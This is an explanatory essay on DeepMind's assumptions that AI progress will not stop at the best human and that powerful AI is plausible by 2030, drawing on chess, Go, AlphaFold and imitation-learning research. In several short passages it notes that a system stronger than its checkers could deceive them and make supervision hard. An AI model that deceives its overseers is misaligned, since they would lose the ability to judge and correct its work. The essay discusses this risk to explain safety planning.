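# Powerful AI by 2030? The "no human ceiling" assumption and the argument over near-term timelines

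## What DeepMind assumed and what the two claims mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, unlike older systems that could do only a single task, such as playing chess or recognising faces. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. AGI was mostly speculative for a long time, but several of the largest AI companies are now trying to build it, including Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

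In April 2025 thirty DeepMind researchers, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how the company means to keep AGI from doing severe harm, by which they mean harm on the scale of humanity. The paper is a research agenda of more than a hundred pages. Its authors had to choose between safety methods, and the choice depends on what one expects of AI. A method with strong theoretical guarantees is no use if it is ready ten years too late. So they wrote down what they expect, as five assumptions:

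1. **Current paradigm continuation.** For the foreseeable future, developers will go on building leading AI systems as they do now, by applying growing computation and data to learning and search, with steadily better algorithms.
2. **No human ceiling.** AI capability on a task will not stop advancing once it equals the most capable human.
3. **Uncertain timelines.** Nobody knows when highly capable AI will arrive, and a wide range of dates is plausible, including dates before the end of the 2020s.
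4. **Potential for accelerating improvement.** AI that automates research could speed up the making of better AI, which would speed up research again.
5. **Approximate continuity.** Capability will not make large sudden jumps so long as computation and research effort grow gradually.

Samuel Albanie, who worked mainly on this part of the paper, told the podcast host Filan in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* that the team had been relying on some of these assumptions without spelling them out. He also said that the assumption about the current paradigm would still hold if developers dropped the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, but not if they reached AGI by copying human brains into computers.

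No human ceiling and uncertain timelines are claims about how far AI will advance and how soon, while the other three are about how it will get there. Those three still matter to the argument over timelines, because someone who expects current methods to stall, or expects AI to speed up its own development, will give a different date.

### How developers build a model today

A current model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Developers train the model rather than writing rules for it to follow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, the training algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong.

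Training a language model starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next word or word fragment from the text before it. The training text is enormous, and people wrote most of it. A network that predicts well has learned grammar, many facts, and at least how people's reasoning appears in writing.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model attempts a problem many times, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that score well. The scores may come from a person, another model, or an automatic check such as running a computer program against its tests. Pretraining rewards resemblance to what people have already written, while reinforcement learning with an automatic check rewards results, whether or not any person would have reached them the same way. This difference recurs throughout the argument about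 a human ceiling.

A trained model can do better if it gets more computation for each question, which is called test-time compute. The model can write out many intermediate steps before it answers, or produce several answers and select one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from test-time compute and from training after the pretraining stage, and less from sheer size. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

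Researchers measure how good a model is with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, but it is easy to read too much into the scores. A score compares a model with people only if people took the same test under the same conditions and with the same tools. Burnell and colleagues find that existing benchmarks mostly lack robust comparisons of this kind. Public test questions can also leak into the training data. The safety report describes an "evaluation gap" in which tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, since real work is messier than a test.

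### The first claim: no stop at the best human

Shah and colleagues assume that "advances in AI capabilities will not cease once they achieve parity" with those of the most capable human for a given task. The assumption sets no minimum speed, so even very slow progress beyond the best human would satisfy it.

The "no human ceiling" assumption is only that AI capability is not limited to the level of the best humans. It allows for other limits. In *From AGI to ASI*, a later DeepMind paper on what might follow AGI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that even a superintelligent system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physics and the theory of computation limit what any system can do.

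The wording is weaker in the paper's opening summary, where the team say they "do not see any fundamental blockers" at human level and therefore treat more powerful AI as a serious possibility. The stronger wording, "will not cease", is a prediction, which needs more evidence than a report that they looked for blockers and found none. The weaker version is probably enough for planning, though, since people can prepare for a serious possibility without being sure of it.

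Either version matters to a safety team because somebody has to judge the model's work. Training depends on a signal that an output was good or bad, and so does any check after training. This is routine while the model is weaker than the person checking it, but once it is stronger, the checker may be unable to tell a brilliant answer from a plausible mistake or a deliberate deception. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the company's announcement of the paper, gives the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in a game of Go. The move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and even Go experts did not realise at first how good it was. The end of a Go game settles whether such a move was good, but many real decisions have no clear outcome to judge them by, or it comes too late.

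Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as AI's abilities pull further ahead of its human supervisors', and harder still when the system works faster than people and produces more. If AI stopped at the level of the best humans, a developer could hire those humans and hope to keep up at least on quality. The DeepMind team do not count on that, so their plan has AI systems help people judge the output of other AI systems. They think AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work of safety research.

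### The second claim: plausible by 2030

The team write that they are "highly uncertain" about when powerful AI will arrive and "find it plausible" that it will be developed by 2030. They give no probability. They use "short timelines" to mean that Exceptional AGI, a very high bar discussed further in the next part, arrives before the end of the current decade. Longer timelines remain plausible too.

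"Plausible" is much weaker than "likely". Most people would call a one-in-ten chance plausible. So the claim could be sound in 2025 even if the system does not exist in 2031, just as a dry afternoon does not refute a forecast of a 10 per cent chance of rain. To overturn the claim, a critic has to argue that the chance was negligible on the evidence then available. Showing that 2030 is too early as a best guess is easier, but it would not overturn the claim.

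Albanie told Filan that the choice of 2030 came partly from an Epoch study of whether the inputs to AI training could keep growing until that year. Epoch is a research group that tracks AI trends. The date reflects how far ahead anyone had traced those inputs in detail, more than a judgement that AGI is due then. DeepMind therefore takes an "anytime" approach, with safety measures that it could put in place at short notice.

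Neither claim implies the other. Someone looking back from late in the century could find any of four histories:

| | Exceptional AGI arrived by 2030 | Exceptional AGI arrived later |
|---|---|---|
| **AI went on improving past the best humans** | Systems matched top specialists within the decade and then outgrew the people checking them. | Chips, power, data or ideas ran short and progress was slow, but nothing special happened when AI reached human level. |
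| **AI stopped at the best humans** | Systems matched top specialists within the decade and stayed there. | AI crept up on the best people over decades and then stayed level with them. |

The bottom-left history is possible because the Exceptional bar sits at the 99th percentile, a little below the very best. AI would still have large effects in that history. Shah and colleagues note in a footnote that just automating present human abilities, and running them at much larger scale and speed, could produce results beyond anything humans accomplish. A limit on how well AI can do each task would not equally limit what a million copies could achieve by working through the night.

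### Where the bar sits, and what that does to the date

The bar for Exceptional AGI comes from *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which proposed a series of levels instead of a single threshold. The paper originally called this level "Virtuoso AGI", and Shah and colleagues renamed it in 2025. An "Emerging" system is equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, while "Superhuman" means better than everyone. To earn a general rating, a system must reach the level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of the day as Emerging. DeepMind's safety team picked the Exceptional level because Morris and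 colleagues expect many of the worst risks to appear around there, where a system that outperforms its operators across a wide range of tasks could also deceive them.

Albanie said the 99th percentile is taken among adults who have the skill. He was answering Filan's objection that anyone who learns ten words of a rare language, or the bare basics of juggling, is already better at that skill than 99 per cent of people. For juggling, Albanie would count people as having the skill if they can keep perhaps three balls in the air.

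Comparing a system only with adults who have the relevant skill sets a much higher bar than comparing it with all adults. Suppose that 2 per cent of adults can juggle three balls. The 99th percentile of all adults is then only the median juggler, whereas the 99th percentile of jugglers is about one adult in 5,000. Exceptional AGI has to meet the second standard across most intellectual work, so it must be better than 99 in 100 practising lawyers at law, and likewise for programmers and chemists. Two careful people could still disagree about whether a system qualifies, because somebody must decide who counts as having the skill. Morris and colleagues also decline to fix what share of tasks a system has to pass, beyond saying that it will be very high and probably short of 100 per cent.

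Other definitions set the bar far lower. Genewein and colleagues use plain "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is the Competent rung of the ladder. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), from outside DeepMind, uses a "well-educated adult" as its standard. Burnell and colleagues, also at DeepMind, propose comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, on ten mental faculties such as memory, attention and reasoning. They also refer to a 99th percentile, but theirs is among people in general, so it is not the same as the Exceptional bar. They add that scoring above the best person in the sample would be a stronger test, but that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. This is a problem for the no human ceiling assumption, which uses the same point of comparison.

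Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is at the far end of the scale. Morris and colleagues define it as outperforming every individual human on a wide range of tasks. Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to reliably beat groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do it perhaps ten times faster. The experts have only the technology of 2010, so they can't win by building an ASI first. A system that only reached expert level across a broad set of tasks would fall between Genewein and colleagues' definitions of AGI and ASI, though they remark that it would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. Morris and colleagues classify a similar system as a grade of AGI.

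These bars are so far apart that a forecast date means little unless we know which bar it refers to. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, AI would reach the Exceptional bar two years after the median human bar if doing so took 100 times more effective compute, and four years after if it took 10,000 times more. Nobody knows the real factor, and the gap would shrink if AI began to speed up research. But a forecaster could consistently give 2028 for one bar and 2032 for the other.

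Older forecasts show the same spread. Shah and colleagues cite a forecasting site whose users, in October 2024, gave an 80 per cent chance that by 2029 an AI would pass for human in long interviews with a panel of judges. They also cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecasts differ partly because they come from different people, and clearly also because they set different standards for AI.

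The forecasts from DeepMind's own leaders have moved closer since then. In September 2026 the company launched an institute to study what comes after AGI, and Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reported it as saying that AGI is close. A month later its co-founder Demis Hassabis predicted a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind in two to three years, down from the three to five he had given earlier in 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese report of his interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes a test Hassabis proposed in February, which most skilled physicists would fail. It gives an AI only the science known before 1901 and checks whether it arrives at Einstein's 1905 papers unaided. Hassabis now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, within the period that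 DeepMind's safety team had only called plausible in 2025.

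## The case that AI progress will not stop at human level

Predicting when AGI will arrive does not settle whether AI will keep improving past the level of the best humans. Shah and colleagues give three reasons for expecting that it will. AI already outperforms every human at several tasks. AI systems are becoming more general, so the number of such tasks should grow. And the team looked for a principled reason why improvement should stop at the level of the best humans and found none.

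### Chess after 1997

Chess offers a long record of what happens after AI passes the best human. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess programs kept improving. By 2024, according to Shah and colleagues, the strongest one had an Elo rating of 3643. The highest human rating is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014.

The Elo system rates players by their results against one another, and only the difference between two ratings matters. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

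E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players have an expected score of one half. Every 400 points of difference multiplies the odds by ten, so a player 400 points ahead should take ten points for each one the opponent takes. For the engine against Carlsen at his peak, d is 3643 − 2882 = 761, and 761/400 is about 1.90. Ten to the power of −1.90 is about 0.0125, and 1/1.0125 is 0.988. Over 100 games the engine should take 98.8 points and Carlsen 1.2. Shah and colleagues call this an expected win rate of 98.8 per cent, though some of the engine's points would come from draws.

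The decimal place is too precise. Engines are rated on games against other engines and people on games against other people, and serious matches between the two are now too rare to show how the scales compare. But the conclusion would hold even if the true gap were 200 points smaller, because the engine's expected share of the points would still be 96 per cent.

Chess engines seem to be approaching a ceiling. In November 2026 the best of them, Stockfish, had a rating of about 3650, hardly more than in 2024. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) points to a likely reason. Experts believe that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, and frequent draws between very strong programs narrow the gaps between their ratings. This ceiling comes from the rules of chess and is hundreds of points above the best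 human, so the "no human ceiling" assumption allows for it.

### How self-play took Go programs past human games

DeepMind's Go programs began by copying people, but later versions learned without human examples. That makes it harder to argue that they only ran human knowledge at high speed. A sceptic could say that of Deep Blue, because grandmasters had helped write its rules for judging a position.

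Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe the original AlphaGo in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. They trained a neural network on 30 million positions from games on a Go server to predict the expert's next move. It was right 57 per cent of the time on positions it had not seen. They then trained a copy of this network to win games rather than to predict expert moves. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. It ended up winning more than 80 per cent of its games against the network that only imitated people.

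AlphaGo still depended on human games to choose which moves to consider. When the team combined its networks with a search through possible continuations, the network that imitated human players guided the search better, even though it was the weaker player. The team suggested that this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves. The full program beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

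In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed the human games altogether. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random weights and the rules of Go, and improved by repeating a loop:

1. The network takes in a board position and gives two outputs: a probability for each possible move (p) and an estimate of who will win (v).
2. A search program tries out 1,600 continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that have gone well so far. This produces a new set of move probabilities (π), which are usually much better than the network's own.
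3. The program picks a move using π, and does the same for both sides until the game ends. The rules then settle the result (z), which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.
5. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which makes them stronger too.

In the fourth step, training reduces the quantity

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

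The first term is large when the network misjudged the winner, and the second is large when its move probabilities differ from those of the search. The third keeps the weights, θ, from growing too large. The network gradually learns to produce immediately the move probabilities that it previously needed 1,600 trial continuations to find, and a new search can then improve on them. The formula contains no measure of human skill, so the training loop does not change when the program passes the best human player.

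AlphaGo Zero needed 36 hours of training to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0. The team then trained a larger network for 40 days, and it won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. The finished network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its first choice immediately and 5,185 when it could search, an early example of what test-time compute can add.

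In the paper's most direct comparison, the team trained a second network of the same design only to predict expert moves. This network was better at predicting what professionals would do, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) puts the final difference at about 500 Elo points, which by the formula above means an expected score of 95 per cent. AlphaGo Zero's learning also followed a different path from that of human players. It arrived at corner sequences that professionals study but later came to prefer variations that were new to them, and it learned "ladders", a capturing pattern that human beginners learn early, only late in its training.

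The method works beyond Go. AlphaZero, built by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, used the same algorithm to learn chess and surpassed the Stockfish of the day after four hours of training. In a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, though it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The team used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate practice games, but training a strong program can take far less hardware. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) reached roughly the original AlphaGo's level in five months with seven graphics processors, using no human games and no search during training.

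### What a game has that most work lacks

Self-play suits games because the program has the exact rules, so a simulated game is as good as a real one, and nobody disputes who won. The program can also practice far faster than a person, who would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million games at ten a day. These advantages have little to do with how hard a game is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) traces the limits of AlphaGo's methods to their need for precise rules or a perfect model of the task. A government negotiating a treaty has no such model. It can't replay the talks a million times, and historians may still disagree decades later about whether the treaty was a good one.

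*Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) reports two further objections from the psychologist Gary Marcus. He argued that AlphaGo Zero was not a blank slate, because its designers had built human knowledge into it, and that it could not handle variations of the game without more training. The first objection gives little support to the idea of a human ceiling, since people designed the program and still lost to it. The second is stronger, because these programs were superhuman at one fixed task but useless at similar ones. AlphaZero needed a separately trained network for each game, whereas a strong human player would manage reasonably well on a slightly larger board.

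The results from games therefore refute the claim that a system made by people can never become better than people, but they don't show that AI can surpass people at every task.

DeepMind's AlphaFold extends the evidence beyond games. It uses a protein's sequence of amino acids to predict the three-dimensional shape the protein folds into. Shah and colleagues, following Morris and colleagues, count it as superhuman because it does this more accurately than the most capable scientists. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, had hoped that techniques like theirs would work on "structured problems" such as protein folding.

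AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had measured, rather than by playing against itself. Although people collected those data, they record how proteins fold, not how people guess they fold, so a system that learns them well need not be limited to the accuracy of a human guess. AlphaFold is a useful second case because it had neither an opponent nor a set of rules that generated unlimited practice.

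AlphaFold is weaker evidence in another way, because people had never been much good at working out a protein's shape from its sequence by eye. It did not have to overtake centuries of accumulated skill, as the Go programs did. It is a little like arithmetic, where computers have beaten people for so long that nobody draws any conclusion from it. Shah and colleagues put more weight on the trend that, as computers became more powerful, AI came to beat everyone at more complex tasks. But laboratories can check AlphaFold's predictions by measuring a protein's structure, and much human work has no equivalent check.

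### From narrow systems to general ones

Deep Blue could only play chess. The language models of the early 2020s could translate, answer questions and do simple sums, usually without separate training for each task, and their successors could also program and interpret images. Shah and colleagues take this trend as a reason to expect superhuman ability on more and more tasks. Their best example was o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. It ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and among the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifying test for the national mathematics olympiad. It was also more accurate than people with doctorates on a set of graduate-level science questions.

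None of these results surpasses the most capable human, which is the standard the assumption sets. The team acknowledge that general systems were mostly "significantly below human expert capability on many tasks". In April 2025, the only superhuman systems were narrow ones, so the argument relied on a forecast that general systems would also surpass the best humans.

One reason to doubt the forecast is that a system able to do many things might be worse at each than a specialist, as a decathlete is slower than a sprinter over 100 metres. AlphaZero is some evidence against this, because its general-purpose learning method beat a chess program that specialists had refined for years. However, each trained copy played only one game. More direct evidence is that AI has since produced new mathematics, including a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations that Genewein and colleagues list among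 AI's recent results.

Genewein and colleagues also point out that AI models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. They conclude that the first system to match the median human on most tasks will already be superhuman on many of them. An AI that levelled off at human ability in every area would be a strange outcome, because its weak abilities would still have to catch up when its strong ones have already passed human level.

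### What an unsuccessful search proves

The most ambitious of the three claims is that no principled argument for a human ceiling exists. Shah and colleagues' main evidence is that they looked for such an argument and did not find one, which they describe as "somewhat anecdotal". They do not say how they searched.

The significance of DeepMind's failure to find a sound argument for a human ceiling depends on how likely its search was to find one if it exists. Suppose a reader starts with a 30 per cent chance that such an argument exists. If the search had a 50 per cent chance of finding it, the reader's estimate should drop to about 18 per cent after the search fails. If the search had a 90 per cent chance, the estimate should drop to about 4 per cent. AI researchers know the technical literature well, which supports the higher detection rate, but they may also be slow to see why their own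 project would stall, which supports the lower one.

A candidate argument has since come from within DeepMind. Genewein and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2025 paper, discuss an "abstraction barrier", the possibility that an AI trained mainly on human concepts cannot form new ones. They treat this as an open hypothesis, but it is the kind of argument that the earlier team reported not finding.

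Shah and colleagues add two arguments that don't depend on the search. They argue first that many superhuman systems appear to work very differently from people, so there is little reason for human limits to apply to them. This is mostly right, though the difference can be exaggerated. Silver, Hubert and colleagues thought AlphaZero's selective search was arguably more "human-like" than that of older chess engines, but it still looked at 80,000 positions a second, which no person does. Their second argument, Shah and colleagues' case from computation, is that AI's abilities have risen strongly with computation, which can keep growing. But researchers measured most of that relationship on general systems that were below expert level, and the dispute is over whether it continues beyond the best humans.

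Perhaps the better argument is that a ceiling at human level would need a cause related to humans. AI progress could stall for lack of chips, money or ideas at any level of ability, and it would be a coincidence if that happened just as AI matched the best people. Biology limits human brains, which have to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, but data centres don't have these limits. The serious candidates for such a cause come from how developers train AI, which learns from human writing and often from human judgement. An AI that could only imitate its examples might well stop near the level of the people who produced them.

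### Is there room above human intelligence?

Theorists have also asked how intelligent any system could possibly be. Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that scores an agent by its average performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate. Simpler tasks count for more, with each extra bit in a task's shortest description halving its weight. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, favours the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the best expected results over all of them. AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer can run it, but some programs come closer to it as they get more computing power. Genewein and colleagues use the measure to argue that intelligence is a continuous scale on which human level is not a special point. This shows that the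 idea of a more intelligent machine is coherent, but not that anyone can build one, and the known brute-force approximations need rapidly growing amounts of computation for each equal step up. It is also not obvious that an average over all computable worlds is the right test of usefulness in this one. Genewein and colleagues themselves describe the theoretical case for taking current methods all the way to superintelligence as neither complete nor conclusive.

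### Copies, speed and shared experience

So far the argument has been about making an individual system better than the best person. Genewein and colleagues describe another route, in which no individual system has to be any cleverer than a human. They list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones:

| Advantage | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| **Input and output speed** | A language model can take in several books in seconds. |
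| **Processing speed** | With more computation, a system can reason faster or follow many lines of thought at once. |
| **Memory** | A system can keep far more in working memory than a person can, and memorise large parts of the internet. |
| **Independence from hardware** | A system can move to a faster or more efficient computer. |
| **Exact copying** | Operators can duplicate a system along with everything it has learned, and start or pause copies as they need them. |
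| **Shared experience** | Copies can pool what they learn, and identical ones can even exchange the raw adjustments to their weights. |

Each new lawyer takes more than twenty years to raise and train, but a developer that trains an equally good AI can run as many copies as its computers allow. All six advantages grow as computers improve. People also gain from better computers, but they can't add memory to their own brains. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively in their view, that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If that continued, work that costs $1 billion to run today would cost about $15,000 in eight years.

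They conclude that AI will probably not get stuck around the human level, or at any rate that groups and organisations of AI systems will not. This leaves open the possibility that individual systems level off while groups of them go on improving.

A large number of copies may not add up to a superhuman group. A single copy might solve a certain problem once in a hundred attempts. If the copies fail independently, and someone can recognise a correct solution, 500 copies have a better than 99 per cent chance of producing at least one. But 500 copies do no better than one if they all fail because they lack the same idea. Human organisations get round this partly by employing people with different training. According to Genewein and colleagues, it is an open research question how far a group of nearly identical language models can get the same benefit.

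Speed has limits too. A biologist who thinks a hundred times faster still has to wait for the cells to grow, and so does a team of a thousand such biologists. Adding workers should help most when the work is mainly thinking and can be divided among them, and least when each step depends on a slow experiment.

### Three meanings of "superhuman"

Writers use "superhuman" for at least three achievements, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. A system is superhuman on one task if it beats every person at that task, as chess and Go programs do beyond reasonable doubt. The "no human ceiling" assumption is also about individual tasks, so these programs are direct evidence for it, but only on the tasks they perform. A safety team needs to know whether AI will also surpass everyone at the work the team supervises, such as writing software or advising a government.

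Being superhuman on nearly all tasks is a far larger achievement than being superhuman in one domain. Genewein and colleagues state that AlphaGo and AlphaFold do not qualify as ASI because each is superhuman in only a single domain. A thousand more systems like them would not add up to one that could take on an unfamiliar problem. ASI would also need exceptional ability at work where it can't check its answers against a final score or laboratory measurement. On this point, the 2025 argument has little evidence beyond a trend.

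Finally, a group can be superhuman even if none of its members is. Companies routinely design and build airliners, which no single person could do. If AI systems improved only until each was as good as the best human, the "no human ceiling" assumption would be false as DeepMind worded it, but large groups of these systems could still produce more work than human supervisors could check.

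## The case that progress will stop or flatten near human level

Critics give several reasons why AI might stop near human level. A model might be unable to learn more than the people who wrote its training text. It might inherit their concepts and never form its own. Some tasks might be so uncertain that skilled people already do about as well as anyone could. Most of these limits are real, but it is harder to show that they fall at human level rather than far above or below it.

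### Can a model outgrow the people it imitates?

Language models begin by imitating human writing. Someone who learned medicine by perfectly imitating an average doctor would become an average doctor, with the same blind spots. More computation would only make a model's imitation more exact.

Samadi and Schuppert (2025) argue in *Flexible Swarm Learning May Outpace Foundation Models in Essential Tasks* that AI can only interpolate, or fill the gaps between examples it has already seen. Their main reason is the "curse of dimensionality". Suppose a hospital records each measurement of a patient as low, normal or high. Three measurements allow 27 kinds of patient, and a busy ward will soon have treated every kind. Thirty measurements allow about 200 trillion, far more than the number of people who have ever lived, so a critically ill patient may have no close match in any database. To draw any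 conclusion about such a patient, a system needs prior knowledge of how bodies work. Samadi and Schuppert argue that if people supply that knowledge, the system can never surpass human expertise, and if the system extracts it from the data, there is no guarantee that the pattern holds for the new case.

The first half of this dilemma is mistaken because knowing the rules of a subject is different from knowing everything that follows from them. People gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go, and it still found ways of playing that were new to professionals. The second half is true, but it describes a difficulty with learning from examples in general. Doctors learn that way too, and they have no certainty when they reason from past patients to a new one. Samadi and Schuppert themselves expect a large model to outpace human decision-making where new cases resemble old ones, and they recommend networks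 of small AI agents for other cases.

A more modest claim is that imitation alone can't produce a model better than its sources. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained small language models to predict the next character in written records of human games, without giving them the rules or showing them a board. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. Both reached a rating of about 1500.

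The explanation is that the models were in effect taking a vote. Suppose five judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are:

P = 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

There are 10 ways for exactly three of the five judges to be right, and 5 ways for exactly four to be right. The majority is right 83.7 per cent of the time, although no single judge is right more than 70 per cent of the time.

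A model that learns from all five judges learns how their answers to each question are split. If it then picks answers at random in those proportions, it will be right 70 per cent of the time, like a single judge. If it always picks the most common answer, it will be right 83.7 per cent of the time, like the majority. Lowering a setting called temperature makes a model pick its most probable output more often, and at low temperatures it does so almost always. Zhang and colleagues proved that, when every expert contributes equally to every kind of question, a model that reproduces the proportions exactly can't beat the best expert, because an average can't exceed the highest score in it. Their chess models had to run at low temperature to surpass the players they learned from.

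Voting fails when everyone makes the same mistake. If all five judges learned from one bad textbook, their majority is again right only 70 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, because the wrong answer is a popular misconception, the majority does worse than any of them, at about 32 per cent. A third chess model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues connect with a lack of diversity in the data. The same problem arises when people average forecasts from AI systems. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts, so another forecast from a similar model adds little.

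The chess result refutes the claim that an imitator can never beat the people it imitates, but a rating of 1500 is far below the best human players. Voting helps by removing blunders, so it would help less when the imitated players are strong and make fewer of them. It also can't supply an idea that none of the players had.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways for a model to outperform its sources and tests them in an invented world of fictional people and places. The first is voting, which the paper calls "skill denoising". A model trained on the writing of 100 simulated experts, who each had only a fifth of the facts right, answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. Each expert's mistakes were different, so the right answer got about 20 votes while the wrong ones were scattered. In "skill selection", experts write mostly about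 what they know, as lawyers write more about law than about surgery, and the model learns whom to follow on which topic. In "skill generalization", the model combines facts that no single source had together. If one author knows who founded a company and another knows where that person was born, a reader of both can name the founder's birthplace.

With selection and generalization, the ceiling would be what humanity has written down plus whatever follows from combining it. No individual's knowledge is nearly that broad. But within a single skill, the best specialist may already know most of what others have written, so the argument from imitation is still partly persuasive there.

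The argument that training on human text limits models to roughly human level is also weakened somewhat because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A chemist runs an experiment and then types the result, while a model has to predict the result without running the experiment. Training rewards the model for predicting such results correctly, even when the chemist could not have predicted them. Models fall short of perfect prediction in practice, but not because training aims only for human-level ability.

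### A rule that similarity could not supply

Defenders of the interpolation view can accept all this and still say that the model is only blending examples. This is hard to settle with a large language model because nobody can rule out that its training data contained something similar. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, tested a very small transformer on a problem where blending gives the wrong answer.

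The problem uses a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray withheld the correct result for one of them throughout training. Suppose the missing pattern is 111, whose result is 1. The most similar patterns, 110, 101 and 011, each contain two 1s and give 0, so any method that predicts by similarity will output 0. Gray proved that several standard interpolation methods must fail in this way.

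The transformer's one source of help was having to predict several steps in a row. A wrong guess about the missing pattern led to errors at later steps, where training did correct it. In the first trials, it recovered the missing result in only 8 of 80 runs. With longer training on patterns that had failed at first, it succeeded in 47 of 60. With a related rule that left 24 patterns visible instead of seven, it succeeded in all ten runs when it had to predict several steps, but in none of ten when it had to predict only one.

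This is a counterexample to the claim that such networks can't, even in principle, go beyond interpolation. It doesn't show that they can go beyond their evidence, since two steps of the row logically determined the missing result. The network used clues in the data to infer something nobody had shown it, as much scientific work does. It is still unknown how often this happens when a company trains a large model on ordinary text.

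Developers no longer train models only to imitate people. They also use reinforcement learning, which gives a model a different goal, as self-play did in Go, but requires a reliable way to score attempts. Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for new human text, which may run short.

### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues discuss the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis from their co-author Alexander Lerchner. The concern is that a model could combine human knowledge brilliantly and still be using human concepts. Current models learned about force and causality from text by people who already had those concepts, whereas humans had to extract them from the physical world through centuries of observation and testing. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because something has to experience the world and connect it to the symbols the computation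 uses.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the idea with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism to build on. If so, the rapid rise in test scores may reflect mastery of what people already know, and progress would slow as models reached the limits of that knowledge. Of the arguments for a ceiling, this one comes closest to explaining why it would be at human level.

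But the thought experiment isn't a fair comparison. A brilliant person shut in a library of that period would not have arrived at general relativity either. Physicists took more than two centuries after Newton to get there, and they had telescopes, electrical apparatus and colleagues. Hassabis's proposed test, which is to produce Einstein's 1905 papers, is closer to what one person has actually done.

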